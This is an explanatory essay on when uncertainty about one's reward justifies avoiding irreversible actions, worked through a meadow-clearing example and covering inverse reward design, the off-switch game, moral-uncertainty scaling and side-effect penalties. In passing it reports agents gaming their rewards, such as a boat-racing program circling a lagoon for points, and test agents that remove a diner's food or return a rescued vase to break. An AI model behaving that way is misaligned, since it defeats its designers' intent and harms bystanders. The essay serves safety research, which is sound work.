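# Uncertainty about one's own reward and the rational case against irreversible actions

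## The argument and a worked example

An agent has reward uncertainty when it does not know exactly what it ought to pursue. It receives a reward signal, the number or instruction by which someone scores it, but suspects that this signal may differ from its true reward, which is what it is meant to value. Many people share the intuition that such an agent should be slow to do anything it cannot undo, and should keep its options open until it knows more. Economists have applied this idea to building on wild land, philosophers to the future of humanity, and computer scientists to robots. Whether the intuition is right depends on several conditions that people usually leave out when they state it.

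### A meadow that the agent can clear only once

Suppose an agent manages a farm with one wildflower meadow. It can leave the meadow alone or clear it for crops, and a cleared meadow never grows back. The agent's designers score it on productive ground, so its reward signal is +1 for every period of crops and 0 for every period of meadow. The agent gives probability 0.7 that this score is right. It gives probability 0.3 that its designers also care about the flowers but forgot them when they wrote the score, in which case each period of crops is really worth −2. The standing meadow is worth 0 either way.

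The usual vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an agent that interacts with its environment step by step. At each step the agent observes a state, which is the situation it is in, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. On the farm, the states are "meadow" and "crops", and the agent's possible actions in the meadow are "clear" and "leave". Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, so anything the agent has learned about its designers' wishes is part of the state too.

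Clearing pays out for ever, and an endless row of +1s has an infinite sum. Discounting deals with this by shrinking later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent adds up

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

so that a reward one period later counts for γ times as much. In the textbook's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a constant reward of +1 comes to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that is 10. Clearing the meadow is therefore worth +10 if the signal is right and −20 if the designers forgot the flowers.

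The agent does not know which of these it will get, so it calculates the expected value by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Doing this for the candidate rewards gives the mean reward.

| Candidate true reward | Probability | Clearing, per period | Clearing, for ever | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is right | 0.7 | +1 | +10 | 0 |
| The designers forgot the flowers | 0.3 | −2 | −20 | 0 |
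| Mean reward | | +0.1 | +1 | 0 |

If the agent must either clear the meadow now or leave it for good, it should clear it, because clearing has an expected value of +1 and leaving it has a value of 0. The margin is small, since a one-in-three chance of the bad case would reduce it to zero.

### Reward as definition and reward as evidence

The textbook model does not allow for the farm agent's doubt about its reward. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent because the reward "defines the task facing the agent". Such an agent may be unsure about the soil or the weather, but not about whether crops are worth +1, because for this agent being worth +1 just means scoring +1. It values clearing at +10, so it clears. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game, but they make the designer alone responsible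 for avoiding such mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an example of such a mistake in practice, a program that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game. The program found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score while it lost every race. The paper models such cases by giving each state a true reward and an observed reward, with a corruption function that turns the first into the second. The two rewards are equal in most states, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0. The paper then defines one agent that maximises expected observed reward and another that maximises expected true reward, given its beliefs about where the corruption lies. Only the second agent has a reason to consider whether its score is wrong.

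Such an agent usually revises its beliefs by Bayesian updating, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* explains as zeroing and rescaling. The agent spreads its confidence over a set of possibilities in shares that add up to 1. When it gets evidence, it sets the possibilities that the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they add up to 1 again. In this example, there are 100 equally likely versions of the farm. The signal is right in 70, and the designers forgot the flowers in the other 30. The designers have fenced off a similar meadow next door in 24 of those 30 versions, but in only 7 of the 70. When the agent sees a fence, it discards the 69 versions without one. The designers care about flowers in 24 of the remaining 31, so the agent's confidence in the −2 rises from 0.3 to about 0.77, and the expected value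 of clearing drops from +1 to about −13.

The reward signal can itself count as evidence of this sort. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should read the reward its designer wrote down as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In their example an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers that it keep to dirt paths and off the grass. She tests it on terrain without lava, and her reward function has nothing sensible in it about lava. A robot that maximises the function as written may drive straight through. Their alternative robot works backwards by Bayes's rule:

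P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is based on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write down a reward if it produces better behaviour in the test environment, as measured by the true reward. A parameter β sets how reliable the designer is. The tests contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour. The robot therefore cannot tell from the written function which of them the engineer had in mind.

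The farm agent could have arrived at its 0.3 this way. If its designers tested their score only on plain grass, the score looked equally good whether or not they cared about wildflowers, so seeing the score should barely change how much the agent doubts it.

In these cases a designer holds the values and the agent has to guess at them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines when goals reduce to maximising a reward, distinguishes this arrangement from one in which the agent maximises reward for its own preferences. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, think an agent that pursues its own preferences can still be unsure of them. They distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about the nature and scope of one's own values, and hold that people, institutions and machines frequently face both. A landowner who has never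 worked out how much wildflowers matter to her is in much the same position as the farm agent, except that she has nobody to ask.

### Five premises

So far doubt has made little practical difference, because both agents clear the meadow. The agent that takes its signal as the definition of value expects +10 from doing so, while the agent that takes it as evidence expects +1. The case for caution requires that the agent can also leave the meadow standing for now and decide later.

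1. The reward signal may be wrong.
2. The action removes options.
3. Evidence about the true reward will arrive while the choice is still open.
4. The agent will use that evidence well.
5. Waiting costs less than the evidence is worth.

Therefore the agent should wait.

Hardly anyone disputes that reward signals can be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a designer's preferences are complex and hard to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy that only approximates them. The argument also requires that the possible error could change which action is best. If the farm agent were unsure whether its true reward was +1 or +3 a period, clearing would be right in both cases, and nothing it learned would change its decision.

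Premise 2 is about an asymmetry, since the agent can always get from the meadow to crops but can never get back. An action is irreversible in this sense if it puts some earlier possibilities out of reach or leaves them available only at a high cost. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of a move as 1 divided by the direct cost of going back. Dyeing a white cloth black, for example, is much easier than making it white again. An irreversible action destroys option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice available for later. The essay gives the example of a person who sensibly supports a tax to maintain Sequoia National Park while unsure of ever visiting it.

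The essay also makes the point behind premise 3, which the everyday intuition tends to leave out. Reversibility is useless to someone who is certain what a strategy is worth, and also to someone who is deeply uncertain but has no way of finding out more. An agent that will know no more in ten years than it does today gains nothing by keeping the decision open until then.

The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than the suspect signal. The farm agent's score reads +1 for crops on both hypotheses, so the agent can't learn which is true by watching the score. Everitt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it misses out on compared with an agent that knew the true reward function from the start. If any true reward function and any corruption of it are possible, then the worst-case regret of every policy is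 at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which the good states are bad and the corruption is reversed, so that both worlds produce identical observations. Their example is a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports maximum reward. The robot may suspect the shower reward, but it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for baking cakes. To tell which reward is corrupt, it needs some assumption about which signals to trust. The farm agent assumes that a fence is a better guide to what its designers want than the score is.

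Premise 4 requires the agent to draw the right conclusion from the fence and then to spare the meadow. Waiting is worth less to the agent if it expects to misread the evidence, or expects its values to have shifted by the time the evidence arrives. Someone else can also interpret the evidence and decide what to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of deference, with a robot that proposes an action and a person who approves or stops it.

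If the signal was right all along, the agent loses +1 for every period it waits, and an agent that waited on every question would be useless. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, remark that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how its owners want their walls painted before it would bake a cake. They want the robot to act under uncertainty, even on plans with large effects, and to pause only at the step that would destroy option value. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies a simple version of this trade-off, in which a decision maker chooses between two rewards, one of unknown value, and can accept a loss to keep taking noisy readings of that value. Delay is often best in this setting, particularly when the two rewards are initially hard to tell apart and the loss from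 each further reading is small. This supports premise 5 in some conditions, but we can infer little from it about cases where one option is clearly ahead or the loss from each reading is large.

Premise 5, that the evidence is worth more than what is lost by waiting for it, nearly establishes the conclusion by itself. The other premises explain how the evidence could have any value. None of the five premises assumes that the agent dislikes risk. The agent weighs gains and losses strictly by their probabilities, so if it should wait, that is because waiting has the higher expected value.

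### Bostrom's version

The best-known informal statement of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He observes that humanity may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes. Even a perfectly reliable genie that granted humanity any future it wished for would be dangerous, since people might agree on a future that looked best when they chose it but was in fact dismal. If humanity is this unsure of its ultimate aims, he argues, there is "a great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, its ability to recognise value and steer accordingly, which requires preventing any existential catastrophe. He wants humanity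 to reach a state with much better judgment, coordination and technology, and with values that have not been corrupted along the way. He does not recommend standing still, and compares the present to a rocket in mid-air, which could cut its fuel use and hover for a while but would then run out and crash.

Bostrom's version relies heavily on premise 4, and critics have attacked that premise. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that a long period of careful reflection is only one possible future, and perhaps not the likeliest. The paper objects to using option value to persuade people who mainly want to prevent future suffering that they should work against extinction. Those people worry that the future will go badly, and in such a future thoughtful people would not be the ones deciding how to use the options that earlier generations had saved. Bostrom effectively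 admits that this could happen when he requires that values survive uncorrupted. On his argument, the value of humanity's options then depends on how likely it is that whoever inherits them will choose well, and he does not estimate that.

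## Why uncertainty about reward does not by itself justify waiting

The farm agent thinks there is a 30% chance that clearing the meadow would be a permanent mistake. If the agent maximises expected reward, this doubt alone is not enough reason to hold off. It lowers the expected reward of clearing, but has no further effect on the decision unless the agent expects to learn more.

### The mean-reward equivalence

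Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the introduction to *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent unable to learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as it would if it were certain that the mean reward was the true one. They call this general result well known and do not prove it, but the proof takes only two lines.

Let P(R) be the probability that the agent gives to a candidate reward R. Let M be the mean reward, so that M(s, a) is the sum of P(R) × R(s, a) over all the candidates, for each state s and action a. Take any policy, and write E for the average over all the sequences of states and actions it might produce. The policy's expected value, averaged over the candidates, is

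Σᵣ P(R) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵣ P(R) R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ M(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first line moves the probabilities inside the brackets, using the linearity of expectation: an average of sums equals the sum of the averages. The second line replaces the inner sum with M, by definition. Every policy therefore has the same value under the full distribution as under the mean reward, so the best policy is also the same.

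The first step requires E to be the same for every candidate reward, which means that what the agent will see must not depend on which reward is true. The fence next door violates this condition because it is more likely to be there if the designers care about flowers. An agent that can look for a fence can follow a policy of clearing mostly in the cases where clearing is good, and the mean reward does not capture this advantage.

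Without a fence or anything like it, the farm agent can clear now for +1, never clear for 0, or clear one period later for 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it clears now. Waiting two periods would reduce the value to 0.81, and longer waits would reduce it further. If the mean were negative, the agent would never clear. Whatever the mean, it has no reason to wait and then clear.

The proof does not refer to irreversibility, and its result does not depend on how far the candidates disagree. If crops were worth +10 a period on one hypothesis and −23 on the other, the mean would still be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 23 = +0.1, and the agent would still clear at once. More doubt can stop it from clearing. With the original payoffs, a 40% chance that the designers want flowers lowers the mean to −0.2, and the agent leaves the meadow alone. But it would then also refuse to clear a meadow that could grow back in a season,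 because it has concluded that crops are bad on average.

### Other routes to caution

Now suppose the agent will learn for certain what its designers want after one period. If it waits, there is a 0.7 chance that it will then clear the meadow for +10, and otherwise it will leave the meadow standing for 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, far more than the +1 from clearing immediately. This is the argument from expected learning, which the five premises describe.

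An agent can also be cautious because it dislikes risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, does not require an outcome twice as good to have twice the utility. A farm agent that counts every loss double would value clearing at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 and leave the meadow alone. The equivalence fails for this agent because it averages the candidates after doubling the losses. Worst-case rules go further and judge an action by the least favourable candidate. But an agent of this kind isn't waiting for anything, since it will refuse to clear for as long as its beliefs stay the same. It will also refuse reversible gambles with the same odds and stakes.

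Finally, the designers can build a penalty into the goal. If they subtract 2 from the agent's total whenever it destroys something it cannot restore, the expected value of clearing falls from +1 to −1, and the agent does not clear. It would make the same choice if it were certain that clearing was worth +1 before the penalty, so its uncertainty about the reward is not the reason it refrains.

These arguments need different kinds of support. Anyone who justifies waiting by the chance to learn has to show that evidence will come, while anyone who justifies it by risk aversion has to defend giving losses extra weight. Designers who add a penalty must already know which losses matter, and if they knew that, they could have included the wildflowers in the score.

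### The common-scale problem

The calculations above add numbers from two different reward functions, and it isn't obvious that this makes sense. Suppose we divide every number in the flower hypothesis by ten, so that a period of crops is worth −0.2 instead of −2 if the designers want flowers. An agent certain of the flower hypothesis would still leave the meadow alone and accept the same gambles, because all the differences shrink by the same factor, so the two versions express the same preferences. But the change can reverse the decision of an agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true.

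| Crops per period if the designers want flowers | Clearing now | Waiting one period for certain knowledge | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 6.3 | Wait |
| −0.2 | 7 − 0.6 = 6.4 | 6.3 | Clear now |

The value of waiting is the same in both rows because the agent that waits never clears the meadow when the flower hypothesis is true.

Multiplying the rewards under one hypothesis by a positive number can change which option has the highest expected reward. Adding a constant to them cannot, because it raises every option by the same amount. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes the general situation for moral theories that score options by "choiceworthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Many such theories fix only the ratios of the differences between options, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive number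 and adding a constant gives another set of scores that represents the same theory.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem. He gives the example of a lottery winner who is 40% confident in an impartial theory and 60% confident in one that favours family. The impartial theory scores a gift to a malaria charity at 1000 and a gift to relatives at 10, while the family theory scores them at 40 and 60. Weighted by confidence, the charity scores 424 and the relatives score 40. If we divide the impartial theory's scores by a hundred, the relatives come out ahead, by about 36 to 28. Makins concludes that a rule gives no real recommendation if its result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

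Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they wrote programs to make decisions for users whose preferences were only partly known. The natural method is to calculate a decision's expected utility under each utility function the user might have, then average the results over those functions. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, warns that the resulting decisions are sensitive to how one writes each function down, and goes back to the axioms of decision theory to ask when this double average gives sensible decisions.

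### Attempts to fix the scale

The farm agent may be able to put its two hypotheses on the same scale. Suppose it is sure that its designers value crops at +1 a period and doubts only whether they also assign −3 to losing the flowers. Then the −2 is +1 − 3, and dividing it by ten would imply that crops are worth a tenth as much to designers who like flowers. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the common ground approach. In its example, a person who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does treats a unit of welfare as worth the same either way. The approach works only where the hypotheses overlap, and it is hard to see what utilitarian and Kantian ethics share that could serve as the unit.

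Another proposal is that all moral theories already place options on a single universal scale. The encyclopedia's objection is that a theory's numbers may be only a convenient way to represent its ranking of risky prospects. It is also unclear what evidence could favour one scaling over another. Designers who value crops at −2 will put up the same fences as designers who value them at −0.2 if the second group's other values are also a tenth as large, so the agent cannot tell from watching them which group it is working for.

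Normalisation sets the scale by a rule. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range between its best and worst available options. On the farm, clearing and leaving differ by 10 on the crop hypothesis and by 20 on the flower hypothesis, so the rule halves the second set of numbers. Clearing now is then worth 7 − 3 = 4, and waiting is worth 6.3, so the agent should wait. But suppose the agent could also poison every wildflower in the valley, which is worth 0 on the crop hypothesis and −200 on the flower hypothesis. The agent would never choose this option, but its availability widens the flower hypothesis's range to 200, so the rule now divides that hypothesis's numbers by 20. Clearing becomes worth 7 − 0.3 = 6.7, which is more than waiting, so the agent should now clear. The encyclopedia reports a related fault: because the rule is applied to each choice separately,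 it can lead an agent into a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Equalising the range over all possible options would avoid this, but many theories, including classical utilitarianism, have no best or worst option.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed equalising the variance instead, which measures how widely a theory's scores spread around their average. This works for at least some theories that have no best or worst option. But computing a variance over infinitely many options requires deciding how much weight each one gets, and there may be no principled way to do so. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the same problem for artificial agents. It considers normalising over every history an agent might live through, but the huge number of very unlikely histories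 should have little influence on the result. To weight the histories by their probability, one must already know how the agent will act, which the normalisation was supposed to help decide.

Makins avoids comparing theories. He suggests that the person deciding should ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true, and then average those desires. They are already on one scale because they all belong to her. This also stops a very unlikely theory from determining her choices just because it assigns enormous stakes, since she needn't care about those stakes as much as the theory requires. Richard Bradley, a philosopher of decision theory, has argued that comparing desires under different suppositions is confused. Makins replies that we make such comparisons with beliefs all the time, for example when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than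 tuberculosis given a positive test. Comparing a person's own desires in this way seems meaningful, but it gives less help to the farm agent, which is supposed to want whatever its designers want and has no independent strength of desire to consult.

The agent could also act on the most likely hypothesis instead of averaging, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. It would then clear the meadow, because the crop hypothesis has probability 0.7 and the flower hypothesis has 0.3. This rule ignores the stakes, and its result depends on how the agent divides up the hypotheses. If the agent splits the crop hypothesis into seven equally likely versions that differ over which crop the designers like best, each version has probability 0.1. The flower hypothesis is then the most likely, even though its probability is still 0.3.

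MacAskill and colleagues maximise expected choiceworthiness by default and use other methods where the expectation is not well defined. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, argues that value comparisons are only sometimes possible. His essay on what information is worth leaves out information about values, partly because the worth of such information may not be well defined. This is a serious problem for the case for waiting, because the farm agent would be waiting for information about values.

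The agent doesn't need an exact scale, however. If a period of crops is worth +1 on one hypothesis, waiting beats clearing whenever it is worth less than about −0.23 on the other. The agent therefore only needs to judge roughly that the flowers matter at least a quarter as much as the crops. An agent that cannot make even this judgment has no expected value to maximise, so the argument for waiting does not apply to it.

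### Whether doubt about values should affect choice at all

Some philosophers reject the whole exercise because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on her beliefs about moral principles. Brian Weatherson, who defends this view, calls it externalism.

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, defends the view that people should act as morality actually requires. Harman considers someone who is 90% sure that an act is required and that failing to do it would be a minor wrong, but 10% sure that the act is deeply wrong. The cautious argument is that this person should refrain because a 10% chance of doing something deeply wrong is too great a risk. Harman objects that if people's moral beliefs settled what they ought to do, those who acted on a false moral view would be blameless, and Harman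 thinks they are not.

Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, adds that facts about the world may be impossible to discover and innocent ignorance of them excuses people, whereas moral truths are in principle accessible and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Weatherson objects to the motive of a landowner who spares her meadow because sparing it might be right. He thinks she should care about the flowers, and he considers her concern with rightness as such a kind of fetishism.

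Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, argues that acting on moral uncertainty does not require this motive, that the motive is not bad, and that the quality of someone's motives does not settle what she should do. In reply to Harman, Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, defends a sense of "should" that picks out a person's best attempt at doing what she has objective reason to do. One can accept this and still blame people for the beliefs that made their best attempt so poor, which weakens the argument that people's moral beliefs excuse what they do.

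According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Podgorski gives a more technical reply. When a person's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, a rule that ignores the moral beliefs will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than another available act. Weatherson also objects that people can be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Trammell has shown that under moderately strong assumptions the rankings of options at successive levels converge, so a person can be sure which option is best while still unsure which rule is right. Harris answers that at any moment we must either decide or keep deliberating, so we can only do our best when forced.

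The replies seem strong enough to preserve the argument for waiting, since someone who has to choose today cannot follow the instruction to do whatever is truly right. The objection also does not apply to the farm agent, because what its designers want is a fact about them, and externalists agree that uncertainty about facts matters to choice. It would apply only if the designers had told the agent to do whatever is morally best. Bostrom's argument is more vulnerable to the objection because it concerns what is really valuable, not what somebody wants. But an externalist could still support keeping humanity's options open on factual grounds, if people who have had longer to think are more likely to do what is actually right.

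## What counts as irreversible, and how lost options are measured

The argument for waiting requires an action that removes options, and the farm example supplies one by assuming that a cleared meadow never grows back. Real actions are harder to classify. In one sense they are all irreversible, because nobody can change the past. An agent that leaves the meadow standing this year has permanently lost this year's harvest. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests asking instead how much of an action's effect would remain if the agent came to regret it and changed course. Some effects fade on their own. For example, if campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue and then stop, other business may well displace it. Other effects last until someone reverses them, and reversal may be difficult or incomplete. The decision therefore depends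 on which valuable possibilities the agent loses and how hard it would be to get them back.

### The price of going back

Suppose the agent can restore a cleared meadow at a cost of c, in today's value, and will learn for certain after one period what its designers want. If it clears now and the signal is right, it gets +10. If the designers want flowers, it suffers one bad period at −2 and then pays c. Clearing now is worth

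0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2 − c) = 6.4 − 0.3c

and waiting one period is still worth 6.3. Clearing now is better only if c is less than about 0.33, which is a third of what one good period of crops is worth. The agent gains just 0.1 by not waiting, the mean reward for a single period, and this has to cover a 30% chance of paying for the repair.

Few repairs would lose the agent less than 0.33 in reward. If the meadow needs one extra period to grow back, and that period also counts as −2, the delay alone loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once the loss from repair exceeds 18, increasing it further makes no difference. An endless run of −2s starting next period is worth −18 today, so the agent would rather keep the unwanted crops than lose more by repairing the meadow, and clearing is worth +1 again, as if the meadow could never return. If the loss is between 0.33 and 18, the agent would undo the damage, but it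 should still wait before clearing. The threshold also depends on how confident the agent is. If it gave probability 0.9 to the signal being right, it should clear now unless repair would lose it more than 7.

Measuring how hard it is to return to an earlier state assumes that the agent can return to it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examines this assumption for AI agents that edit files, change databases and send messages. It sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A deleted public message fails the last condition if people have read it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also classes sending an email as irreversible, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

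Whether an action is reversible can depend as much on the setting as on the action itself. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

### Returning to the starting state

Designers who want to penalise irreversible actions may not know which losses matter. Several researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of lost options that needs no list of what is valuable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a common form:

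reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A penalty is better than a flat prohibition because some jobs require irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which would be forbidden if the agent always had to be able to return to its starting state. With a penalty, the agent can break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

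The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it is for the agent to return to where it started. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of one state from another as the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed to get there and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The unreachability penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current state. On the farm, the penalty is 0 while the meadow stands and 1 once the agent clears it.

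There is a good reason to care about the way back even when nobody knows what is valuable. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a bound on how much an agent can lose by moving between two states. Suppose it can travel from either one to the other, with certainty, in at most k steps. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

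(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

At worst, the agent earns nothing on the way back and then collects whatever it could have collected before. With γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 1 if the return takes one step and about 4.1 if it takes five. As the return gets longer, the maximum loss approaches 10, the value of the best possible future. An agent that can get back quickly therefore cannot lose much, whatever its true reward is. If it cannot get back, the bound does not show whether the loss is serious.

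The unreachability penalty also fails to distinguish small irreversible changes from large ones. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the agent cannot return exactly to the starting state, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a box stood between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushed the box into a corner and could never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushed the box to the right and could still push it back, but the agent would then be on the other side of the box. Neither route allowed an exact return to the start, so both incurred the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

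An agent that can always restore the starting state may still destroy options that have appeared since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it too. Restoring the saved copy returned the file exactly to its starting state, but erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A procedure for removing only the agent's edit preserved the later work in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.

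### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own proposal, relative reachability, considers every state the agent might want to reach. For each one, it compares reachability from the current state s with reachability from the baseline state b, and then averages the losses:

(1/|S|) × Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the box test, moving the box into the corner makes more states unreachable than moving it to the position on the right, because the box can't be moved out of the corner. The agent took the longer, safer route.

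Suppose the farm has three meadows and the agent can clear each one separately. There are eight possible states, one for each combination of standing and cleared meadows, and the agent can initially reach all of them. With γᵣ = 1, the measure gives the following results.

| Meadows cleared | States still reachable | Unreachability of the start | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
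| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Relative reachability penalizes the loss of three meadows more than the loss of one, but clearing the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and clearing the last adds only 0.125. People who love wildflowers would probably consider the last loss worse, since that meadow holds the only flowers left. The measure counts the possible states an action rules out, and that number can be a poor guide to how much the loss matters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help, but it again requires knowing what is valuable.

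### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by what the agent could still achieve for a range of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent can achieve by the standards of Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then pursues Rᵢ as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they define

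Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

New reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing. λ sets the penalty's weight, and Turner and colleagues say it loosely reflects how wrong the designers think the reward may be. Uncertainty about the reward can also lead directly to penalties of this kind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects these penalties with power, an agent's general ability to achieve goals.

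On the one-meadow farm, let one auxiliary reward give +1 for each period of crops and another give +1 for each period of meadow. An agent that clears now can earn 10 under the first and 0 under the second. If it does nothing for one period, it can still earn 9 under the first, by clearing next period, or 10 under the second, by keeping the meadow. The penalty is |10 − 9| + |0 − 10| = 11 and the scale is 19, so clearing reduces the agent's reward by about 0.58λ. This reduction applies once, and the crops are worth +10 according to the agent's signal, so the penalty protects the meadow only if λ is above about 17.

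Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds with auxiliary rewards drawn at random, and the agent avoided the harmful side effect in all five. In the test with a box that could get stuck in a corner, five random rewards were enough, although none had been chosen to represent what the designers really wanted. Their explanation is that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Someone who goes hiking, for example, will take longer to reach the airport and almost anywhere else. Breaking expensive equipment in a factory likewise interferes with most things anyone might want to do there.

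This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty for any particular loss. If the farm agent's auxiliary rewards concerned only wheat and barley, clearing the meadow would incur almost no penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a similar example for impact measures in general. An AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't solve this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one permits the poison.

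### The choice of baseline

Each of these penalties compares the agent's situation with some alternative. The obvious alternative is the starting state. Another is inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues introduced a third, stepwise inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues compared all three on the box test and two conveyor belt tests, with the following results for relative reachability with discounting.

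| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes a diner's food away | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction | Safe | Saves the vase, then lets it break | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

In the sushi test, a dish moves towards a hungry person who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to remove the dish first, even though the meal has nothing to do with its task. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a continuing deviation under the inaction baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

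Stepwise inaction avoids both problems because it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. But comparing outcomes immediately after the action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline already includes the damage. Both research groups therefore simulate the future twice, with and without the agent's latest action, and assume in both cases that the agent does nothing further.

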